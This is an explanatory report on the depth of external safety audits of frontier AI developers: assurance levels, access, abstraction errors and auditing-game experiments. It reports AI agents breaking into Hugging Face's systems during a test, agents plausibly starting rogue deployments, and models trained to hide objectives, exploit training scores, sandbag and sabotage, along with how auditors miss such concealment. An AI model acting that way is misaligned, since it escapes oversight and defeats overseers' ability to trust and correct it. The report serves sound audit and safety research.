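# How Thorough AI Safety Audits Should Be

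## What an AI safety audit is, and what makes one light, exhaustive, rigid or flexible

An AI safety audit is an outside party's check of a company's claims about the safety of its AI systems and the practices around them. The auditor compares those claims with a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The current debate is about audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the set of companies changes as the technology advances.

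Frontier developers make very different kinds of safety claims. A company may claim that its model will not help a user build a biological weapon, that thieves could not copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or that managers would delay a release if tests went badly. Outsiders can verify little of this from public information, because the evidence is in unreleased models, logs, internal messages and employees' memories, and the company decides who sees it.

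Supporters of outside checks disagree about how much checking is enough. Some want exhaustive audits, which examine every system, process and risk that could lead to catastrophe. Others prefer light audits, which require little time, access and money, arguing that these keep pace with the technology and that companies will submit to them. The dispute is easy to confuse because "light" can mean several things, and light and exhaustive audits alike can be rigid or flexible.

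### Audits and their neighbours

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. An auditor can use such results as evidence, but they don't show who can access the model, whether anyone monitors it, or what the company would do about a bad score. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly to include the analysis of organisations. They use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used in training. An audit, as they define it, includes both and relies on deep access to non-public information.

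In a self-assessment the developer judges its own work. Its staff know the systems better than any visitor, but they work for a company that wants to release its product, and Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Internal audit is a more formal arrangement. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a unit that reports directly to the board and, by design, may see anything in the company. A company can hire outsiders to do some or all of this work, which blurs the line, though the unit still serves the board and not the public. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* adds a social worry: internal auditors may go easy on colleagues because they do not want to be the people slowing everyone down. (Apollo Research tests AI models for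 deceptive behaviour, and has an interest in the market for external audits.)

A certificate is something an audit may produce. Developers hold security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2 and display them to customers. The customer learns that the company met a standard, and often not much more. Gomez and colleagues grant that certificates strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but find little evidence that outside assurance reaches a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. ("Assurance" is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies.)

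Some of the best-known outside checks are not quite audits by a strict definition. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026 that four research organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. It also conceded that no standards yet exist for such embedded work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can therefore test whether a particular claim is true, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether the company's precautions are sufficient.

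### Following the rules and being safe

A safety audit checks whether a developer's AI systems are safe, while a compliance audit checks whether the developer follows the law or its own stated policy. Lawyers mix the two terms. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this duty an annual "compliance audit", while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a mandate for "safety audits".

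According to a summary in the National Law Review, the auditors must judge whether the company substantially complies with the act and must assess its internal controls. The act requires the company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A developer could therefore pass by doing everything its framework promises, even if the framework overlooks a danger that later materialises. A company may also fail over a late filing even though its system is safe.

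Auditing safety itself is harder, because someone has to decide what "safe enough" means and what would show it. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot materially help an attacker design a pathogen, and cites tests in which the model failed the relevant tasks. The argument relies on the unstated assumption that the testers drew out the model's full ability. A compliance auditor might confirm that the developer wrote the safety case and ran the tests, but a safety auditor would examine whether that assumption holds.

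The dangers at issue are mostly catastrophic risks, in which a single AI-related event causes mass death or injury, or very large economic damage. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law already in force, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. An Illinois General Assembly bill text has the same figures, and the act Illinois finally passed closely tracks California's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An exhaustive audit, taken literally, would have to examine every way a developer's systems could cause harm on that scale.

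### Bogen's two dimensions

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) offers the most useful existing classification of AI assessments, sorting them by the breadth of the question and the independence of the assessor. Miranda Bogen founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group.

She divides breadth, or scope, into four bands. An exploratory assessment looks for harms without a fixed list, as when testers try out a new model to see what goes wrong. A structured assessment works through a set taxonomy of harms, such as a catalogue of human rights. A focused assessment studies one harm by several methods, and a specific assessment measures one defined thing against a benchmark or requirement. Each band has its own weakness. Exploratory work can find dangers nobody thought to list, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether the assessor did enough, and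 a company exploring its own product can avoid awkward subjects. A specific measurement gives a clear result that a regulator can act on, but it may measure the wrong thing.

In Bogen's scheme, an assessor's independence depends on how much control the assessed company has over what the assessor examines, asks and publishes. The company's own staff are the least independent. The middle level is a reasonably disinterested party that may work under contract and under some restrictions. The most independent assessors are outsiders whom the company cannot constrain at all, but who get less access as a result. METR has done assessments of both of the last two kinds. It assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the working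 notes a model writes before it answers). In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its published account.

The two dimensions vary somewhat independently, so a very specific test can be wholly in-house and a very broad inquiry wholly external. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the same research, Bogen (2025) warned that people use "audit" for many different activities, and that loose terms let lawmakers believe they have passed something meaningful when they have not.

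### Five scales of weight

Bogen did not design her map to measure how heavy an audit is. A specific test may take an afternoon, or many months if someone first has to build the dataset. Five further scales matter in deciding how thorough audits should be, and they only partly overlap with hers.

Coverage is the range of risks and systems that the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Apollo Research instead divides the work by what is examined: the finished system, the design of its training, the plans for deploying it, the security around it and the institutions in charge. An audit can cover many kinds of risk but examine few of these things, or the reverse. It can also start too late. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into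 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose well before any release.

Audits also differ in how much access the auditor gets. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internals, and white-box access opens all of them, including the weights. These terms describe access to the model, but an auditor may need just as much access to the company's staff and documents. An auditor with deep access to the model may still have little access to the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's embedded assessors may receive, among other things, source code, training data, monitoring systems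 and talks with researchers, depending on the task. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Audits differ in how long they last and how often they recur. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week embedded assessment, and Illinois will require an audit every year. Even a long audit is not much help once its findings are out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Gomez and colleagues, using figures from 2024, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that rate, about three major releases would come out between yearly audits.

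Audits also differ in how much of the method is fixed in advance. A fixed test has the same content and pass mark for every company, while in a flexible audit the auditor chooses the methods and may change the scope as findings emerge. Many audits fall in between. Bogen notes that assessments built around a set list of harms rarely dictate how to investigate each one. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process and report, but would let the auditor choose the method. OpenAI describes some of its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with the outside teams using their own methods.

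The last scale is the burden on the company: money, staff time, delay, and the risk of leaking secrets. This burden may not simply follow the auditor's effort. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model itself as high in cost and friction, because they need scarce specialists and can hold up a release. They rate governance audits as low in both, and judge that their findings stay valid longest. These ratings are judgements about internal audits, not measurements, but the reasoning carries over to external ones. Months spent reviewing board minutes and escalation rules could disrupt a developer less than two weeks of tests that must finish before a model can launch.

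Brundage and colleagues bundle several of these scales into four AI Assurance Levels, which run from limited to very high confidence.

### Light does not mean flexible

Take just two of the scales, the amount of work and the freedom of method, and real cases turn up in all four combinations.

| | Method largely fixed in advance | Method largely up to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Little work** | New York City's bias audits of hiring software, under Local Law 144 | The outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in |
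| **Much work** | The European Union's yearly audits of the largest online platforms, under the Digital Services Act | Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI |

Both examples in the left-hand column come from outside frontier AI, since the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

Local Law 144 requires an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the software selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 60%, below the 80% that US employment testing commonly uses as a warning line. An auditor with the data can compute this quickly, and the results are comparable across companies. Bogen judges it poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination, as one might expect of a light, rigid check.

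The European audits are rigid and far heavier. As Bogen describes them, the platform must provide descriptions of its internal controls, historical data and a preliminary risk analysis, and give access to all the data the audit requires. The auditors report on three prescribed types of risk and give one of three verdicts: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The law sets this framework but not every test within it, so these audits fit their category less closely than Local Law 144 fits its own.

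The Hugging Face investigation is an example of a light, flexible audit. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. They were free to follow the evidence, but there was too much of it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers.

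Apollo's assessment, announced in November 2026, is due to last four months. It will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. The assessment is flexible in that it has no pass mark or set test. That flexibility has limits, because OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which employees Apollo can interview, as Mother Jones also reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

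### Four claims in dispute

The disagreement about thoroughness involves four main claims. They are compatible because they concern different scales, and much of the difficulty is designing an audit that respects all four.

The argument for exhaustive audits starts from the size of the possible loss. If one overlooked route can lead to mass death, an auditor who examines only some of the routes has not shown that the system is safe. This argument is about how much the audit covers and how much access the auditor has. The main doubt is whether any auditor could examine every route. Apollo Research also argues that an audit that finds only some of the flaws already lowers the risk.

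Defenders of light audits counter that quick checks keep pace with AI development better than slow ones. They are responding to a real problem. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. But a quick check can still use an outdated test, so speed alone does not ensure that an audit keeps up.

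A third claim is that developers overfit to fixed tests, improving the score without improving the property the test should measure. The test then loses construct validity, meaning it no longer measures what its designers say it measures. This danger comes from fixing the method in advance, and it applies to a long, expensive examination as much as to a short one.

The fourth claim is that a burdensome audit gives the audited company a reason to weaken it, by lobbying for softer rules, restricting access, or choosing and paying auditors who want to be hired again. An auditor who loses independence through money, dependence on access or familiarity is said to be captured, and can carry out a very long audit and still find nothing.

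## Four levels of audit depth, what each can detect and what each costs

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades the audit, not the company. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor, or with limited assurance that they look fine. Other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. For the top of their scale, Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control, where inspectors have to allow for a government that is trying to cheat.

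The proposal appeared alongside a new non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that will also run a few pilot audits to get the practice started. It does not intend to become an auditor itself. The Decoder reports that it had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. Insurers would use audit results to set their prices, so at least one donor has a commercial interest in audits becoming common.

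### What the auditor does at each level

The table gives the levels as Brundage and colleagues described them in January 2026. Access is cumulative: each level adds to the one below.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; safety cases, decision records, some training data; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; full access for several separate teams |
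| **Methods** | Tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to make the system misbehave; document review | Repeating some of the company's own tests; comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the chips themselves; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| **Can detect** | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs |
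| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties | Evasion techniques that no one has thought of |
| **Feasible** | Now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

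At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system and takes most of what the company says on trust, including its written statements about how it trained the model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That is better than the company's own word, but it soon goes out of date and provides little information about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields would not call this an audit.

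An AAL-2 auditor still starts from the company's documents but draws conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether the results hold up, and they ask staff how release decisions are made in practice. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, and confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. These checks can expose sloppy work, but the auditor has to assume that the areas they sampled resemble the areas they didn't, and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

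AAL-3 requires much less of that trust. The whole company is in scope by default, and the lead auditor stays for years. The audit includes compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power. Training a large model takes so much computing power that a complete account should reveal a major undisclosed training run. But Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

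AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. Several teams work separately, so that a mistake or a bribe in one does not affect the others' work. They test some chips to destruction to look for tampering, and attack their own verification methods to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues envisage it being used, for example, to check that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Governments would probably have to take part, because some of the evidence would concern national security.

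The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss fraud. From AAL-3 upwards, they also look for deliberate deception, so the rules on independence are stricter. An AAL-1 auditor has to disclose conflicts of interest, while an AAL-3 auditor may not take the audited company's money.

### Being right about the part and wrong about the company

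Audits at higher levels also cover more of the company, to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. This happens when an auditor reaches a correct finding about what they examined, but they or their readers wrongly treat it as a finding about the company's overall risk. Such an error can arise in at least four ways.

An audit that examines only the best-behaved system suffers from what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many systems, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may find the flagship product well controlled but miss a riskier system. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise from internal use of AI systems, and that these risks depend partly on whether the company's monitoring covers every system.

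"Configuration drift" means that a system's settings change and the audit no longer describes the system. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its filters, standing instructions, memory and tools as well as its model. If the company relaxes a filter or adds a tool a week after the audit, the risk may change even though the model hasn't. The same mismatch can occur during the audit if the company gives the auditor a test version with different settings from the public one.

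Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with the same project when a user spreads the work over several chats, or when software links many of its actions together. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk inside strong controls. An auditor who tests only the model can therefore be too lenient or too harsh.

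The fourth error is to check security at the wrong boundary. An auditor might find that the public interface has good passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but never check the servers that store the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

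Brundage and colleagues insist that abstraction errors are not rare. They base this on how AI companies work, not on a count of audits that went wrong, so how often each error occurs is unknown. The reasoning is still convincing, especially about drift, since developers change their products all the time. The remedy is less clear. To judge a whole company, an auditor has to combine findings about its models, computing hardware and management into a single assessment of risk, and Brundage and colleagues admit that how to do this still needs research. Without such a method, a broad audit may turn into many shallow ones.

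### An example: a safe product and a riskier internal version

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that refuses to help with cyberattacks and that has filters to block most attempts to get around those refusals. The developer's engineers use a newer, more capable version that can edit the company's code and use the internet. They have switched off its filters because they interfered with their work.

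An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks testing the chatbot with and without the filters and reading the company's account of its safeguards. The auditor reports no evidence that the chatbot can reliably help with novel attacks. The report is accurate, but it doesn't mention the internal version, because the auditor never learned of it.

An AAL-2 auditor would quite likely find out about the internal version. Over several months of interviews, an engineer may well mention a tool that the whole team uses every day, and the records of computing use may include it. The auditor could then test it, and might conclude that the company followed its release rules for the chatbot but had no rules for internal use. But managers who wanted to hide the internal version could leave it out of the records and steer the interviews towards other teams. The auditor would then probably give the company a good report.

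An AAL-3 auditor could find the internal version without being told about it. They would see from the continuous record of computing use that a large system was running, and they would have the authority to examine it. They would conclude that the company's riskiest system is one the public never sees. To prevent this, managers would have to falsify the monitoring data. AAL-4 auditors check for such falsification by comparing the logs with evidence from the chips, so they could report both the internal version and the attempt to conceal it.

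If the company is honest, AAL-3 adds little in this example, because the AAL-2 auditor has already found the problem. Three weeks of AAL-1 testing might have been enough if someone had directed the auditor to the internal version. The four levels combine breadth and depth, but choosing the right system to audit can matter more than spending more on the audit.

### Costs and recommendations

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. They give these figures "with very high uncertainty", and there is little to check them against, partly because METR, which has done much of the existing work, accepts no payment for its assessments. The estimates also don't separate the auditor's fee from the developer's costs, such as staff time or a delayed release.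 Automation may make audits cheaper, though Brundage and colleagues expect that higher stakes could justify spending the savings on more testing.

A leading developer could afford an AAL-2 audit even if the cost figure is several times too low. Secrecy is probably the harder problem. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes disputes over information that a company considers a trade secret but an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

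Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. They don't settle which systems need AAL-3 or AAL-4, or when. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and called for research and pilots on both.

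The paper argues for outside audits partly because commercial pressure gives developers a reason to cut corners, yet the two levels it recommends for now work properly only if the developer isn't hiding anything. The advice is still defensible as a first step, because carelessness is worth catching and a company that has to lie to an auditor takes a bigger risk than one that stays silent. But a clean AAL-2 report would not be good evidence against deliberate concealment.

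### Has anyone reached AAL-2?

As of late November 2026, no auditor appears to have claimed AAL-2 or higher. Assessors seldom use these terms, so the best way to judge an audit's level is to compare the work with the definition. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises AAL-2 and above as deep access for at least several months, covering governance, risk management, security and safety processes as well as the systems themselves.

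The clearest examples of AAL-1 are reviews of a developer's own risk report. One of the first AAL-1 audits, according to Brundage and colleagues, was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model works against the people who use it. For that review, METR used test results, the observed behaviour of released models and some non-public evidence from Anthropic. METR (2026) did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, this time with an unredacted copy of the report.

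Other assessments match AAL-2 in some respects and AAL-1 in others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which an audit of public products would have missed. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the assessment the most rigorous independent one of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. However, the assessment covers only one month and concentrates on misaligned agents, so it does not audit each company's security and governance as a whole.

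In July and August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. That is close to AAL-2 access, but the work lasted three weeks and covered one system. OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

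Apollo Research's four-month assessment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but its scope is too narrow. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study training, tests and internal use, but only for the risk that models covertly work against their developers. Interviews are also restricted. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four outside assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An AAL-2 auditor would have to check this. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would come somewhat closer to AAL-2 because it would cover how test results affect release decisions.

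METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to AAL-2 so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. CNA reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks and practices. If METR stays for months and examines security and governance as well as the models, the audit could qualify as AAL-2, but not as AAL-3, because Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. Anthropic is also developing three tiers for evaluators, but these grade what an evaluator may see and publish, not how much confidence the findings deserve.

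The forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026 therefore looks too optimistic. The absence of a completed audit does not refute it, because it was about readiness. But Brundage and colleagues made it conditional on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets, and neither the methods nor the protections were in place by the middle of the year. Evaluators were still negotiating over trade secrets in October, and OpenAI still said in November that embedded assessments had no standards. The forecast dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 have not arrived, and they depended on significant investment starting soon. An AAL-3 auditor would need the authority to examine any system and continuous access to internal messages about safety. No developer is known to have granted an outsider both, so AAL-3 is unlikely to be feasible by early 2027.

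## The argument that audits must be thorough enough to cover catastrophes

The audits that developers allow today can catch carelessness but would probably miss deliberate concealment. People who want more than this argue from what could go wrong. Their case has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that frontier AI could cause are irreversible.
2. Those harms can begin in parts of a system or company that a narrow audit skips.
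3. A developer's own assurances are not enough to rule them out.
4. Deeper audits find more of the flaws that lead to them.

Proponents of this argument conclude that audits of frontier developers must be both deep and broad. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that deeper audits find more. Experiments testing that claim have had mixed results.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

A company can withdraw and retrain a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it cannot recall a pathogen or a stolen copy of a model's weights. Safety training offers little protection after a theft, because the thief could undo it with further training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safeguards.

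Learning from accidents works for small accidents but offers no protection against the first large one. A critic may point out that engineers usually make technology safe this way, and that AI accidents so far have left time to learn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, outside investigators could still spend days working out what had happened.

Still, irreversibility is more a reason to audit early than to audit thoroughly. The audit has to come before the irreversible step, which may be training a model, first using it inside the company, or releasing it. A yearly audit, for example, cannot prevent a theft that happened the month before, however thorough the audit is.

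### Where a narrow audit does not look

An abstraction error occurs when an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. The most serious ones involve models that no customer has used. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that thieves could steal such a model if it is poorly secured, or it could break out of its containment if it is capable enough. Both could happen before release, so an auditor who tests only released products would be too late to prevent them.

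A narrow audit can also lead to wrong conclusions about what it does examine. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a system's filters separately from the model behind them. If the system refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model or the filter blocked it, and so can't predict what would happen if an engineer turned the filter off. Such an auditor can't see the training data either. Researchers who had access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material in them that others had overlooked.

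Narrow audits have blind spots, but so do broad ones, because no auditor can check for a danger that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart show how this problem arises in a typical evaluation. The evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design a simpler task to stand in for each one, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model fails, they infer that it is safe. The inference holds only if the list is complete, if no model could cause the harm while failing the simpler task, and if the evaluators drew out everything the model can do.

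Barnett and Thiergart think experts might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since the experts only need to anticipate what a human attacker could think of. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, which may find ways to cause harm that no human would notice.

This objection rules out a literally exhaustive audit, but it doesn't much weaken the case for a broad one. Auditors have some chance of finding an unlisted danger if they may follow leads into any department, but very little if they have only a checklist. Even after a broad audit, they can't honestly report that nothing remains to be found.

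Barnett and Thiergart draw a harsher conclusion, that regulators should make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and should halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They say many of these assumptions cannot be justified today, so a strict version of this rule would stop frontier development as well as making audits more thorough.

### Why the company's word is not enough

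Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence what outside assessors see, when they see it and what they publish. Casper and colleagues explain that a company might use that influence because a deeper inspection could expose weak performance or poor risk management, which would damage its reputation and perhaps make it legally liable. They cite Google, which told the European Union in 2021, without giving evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

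However, developers sometimes publish unflattering findings about themselves. Anthropic's staff wrote or co-wrote most of the experiments described below, including several in which the company's own auditing methods missed problems. A candid developer may well know more about its flaws than any outside auditor could learn.

Outsiders cannot tell from what a company publishes whether it is being candid or selective, which is a good reason to have an outside audit. The audit needs to be deep because an auditor who relies on the company's documents will repeat any omissions in them.

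### Whether deeper audits find more

Casper and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect audits to miss faults. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. With a finite number of queries, testers can show that a fault exists, but they can't show that there are none without further assumptions.

White-box access lets auditors calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. They can also train the model further to see whether dormant abilities surface, and study its internal activity. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, they can only look for pandering across many conversations. White-box access also lets them check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use that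 activity to tell the two groups apart, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics.

Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Developers object that all this could leak. Proponents reply that auditors can work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Designing a restricted interface that was both flexible and secure was still an unsolved problem in 2024. Researchers also could not yet fully analyze a large model's internals, so the stronger assurance expected from white-box access was still mostly a prospect.

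Researchers measure what auditors find by holding auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a secret flaw and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams with different access to the model searched for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it, which was encouraging because the model had learned to hide it. But with only four teams, nobody can separate the effect of access from that of skill.

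Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) used AI agents instead. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals solved Marks's game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Training-data search and the tools for inspecting internals were key to winning, which supports the case for deep access. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

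*AuditBench* is a larger test with a less clear result. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of encouraging emotional attachment, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

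With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied fragments of text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which do use the model's internals, did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

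The investigator's limits explain part of this. It often ignored a useful tool, or saw the right clue but failed to form the right theory. It was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the tools. The best "black-box" method also wasn't available to every customer, because a normal chat window doesn't allow it. There is still a case for giving auditors access, but they may gain more from unusual ways of prompting the model than from its weights.

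*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. The auditors had 160 person-hours and some access to the models' internals, but classified only one of the five correctly. They missed a model that was underperforming and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. The other team had built the models to fool them, so the exercise resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a routine inspection. It also shows a drawback of deeper audits that the argument leaves out, since more evidence gave the auditors more ways to be wrong.

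At the other extreme, a light audit was enough to catch models that did not hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher correctly identified all five models within two hours. The tester's summary exposed only one saboteur. The transcripts from the other two also contained incriminating passages, but the average scores obscured them, and the researcher found them only by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

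Together, the games support a weaker premise than the argument needs. Light methods can catch flaws that a model doesn't hide. Deeper access helps with some hidden flaws if the auditor has the skill and tools to use it, but even a deep audit often fails against determined concealment.

All these flaws were planted, so the results may not carry over to flaws that develop by themselves, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate how well audits would find those. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because narrow training leaves a small and readable trace inside the model. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than one that reasons its way to doing so, because its written reasoning won't reveal the underperformance. Anthropic's agents did find one behaviour nobody had planted, Claude's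 tendency to drift into a state the company calls "spiritual bliss". This shows that the methods can find natural behaviours, but nobody knows how many they missed.

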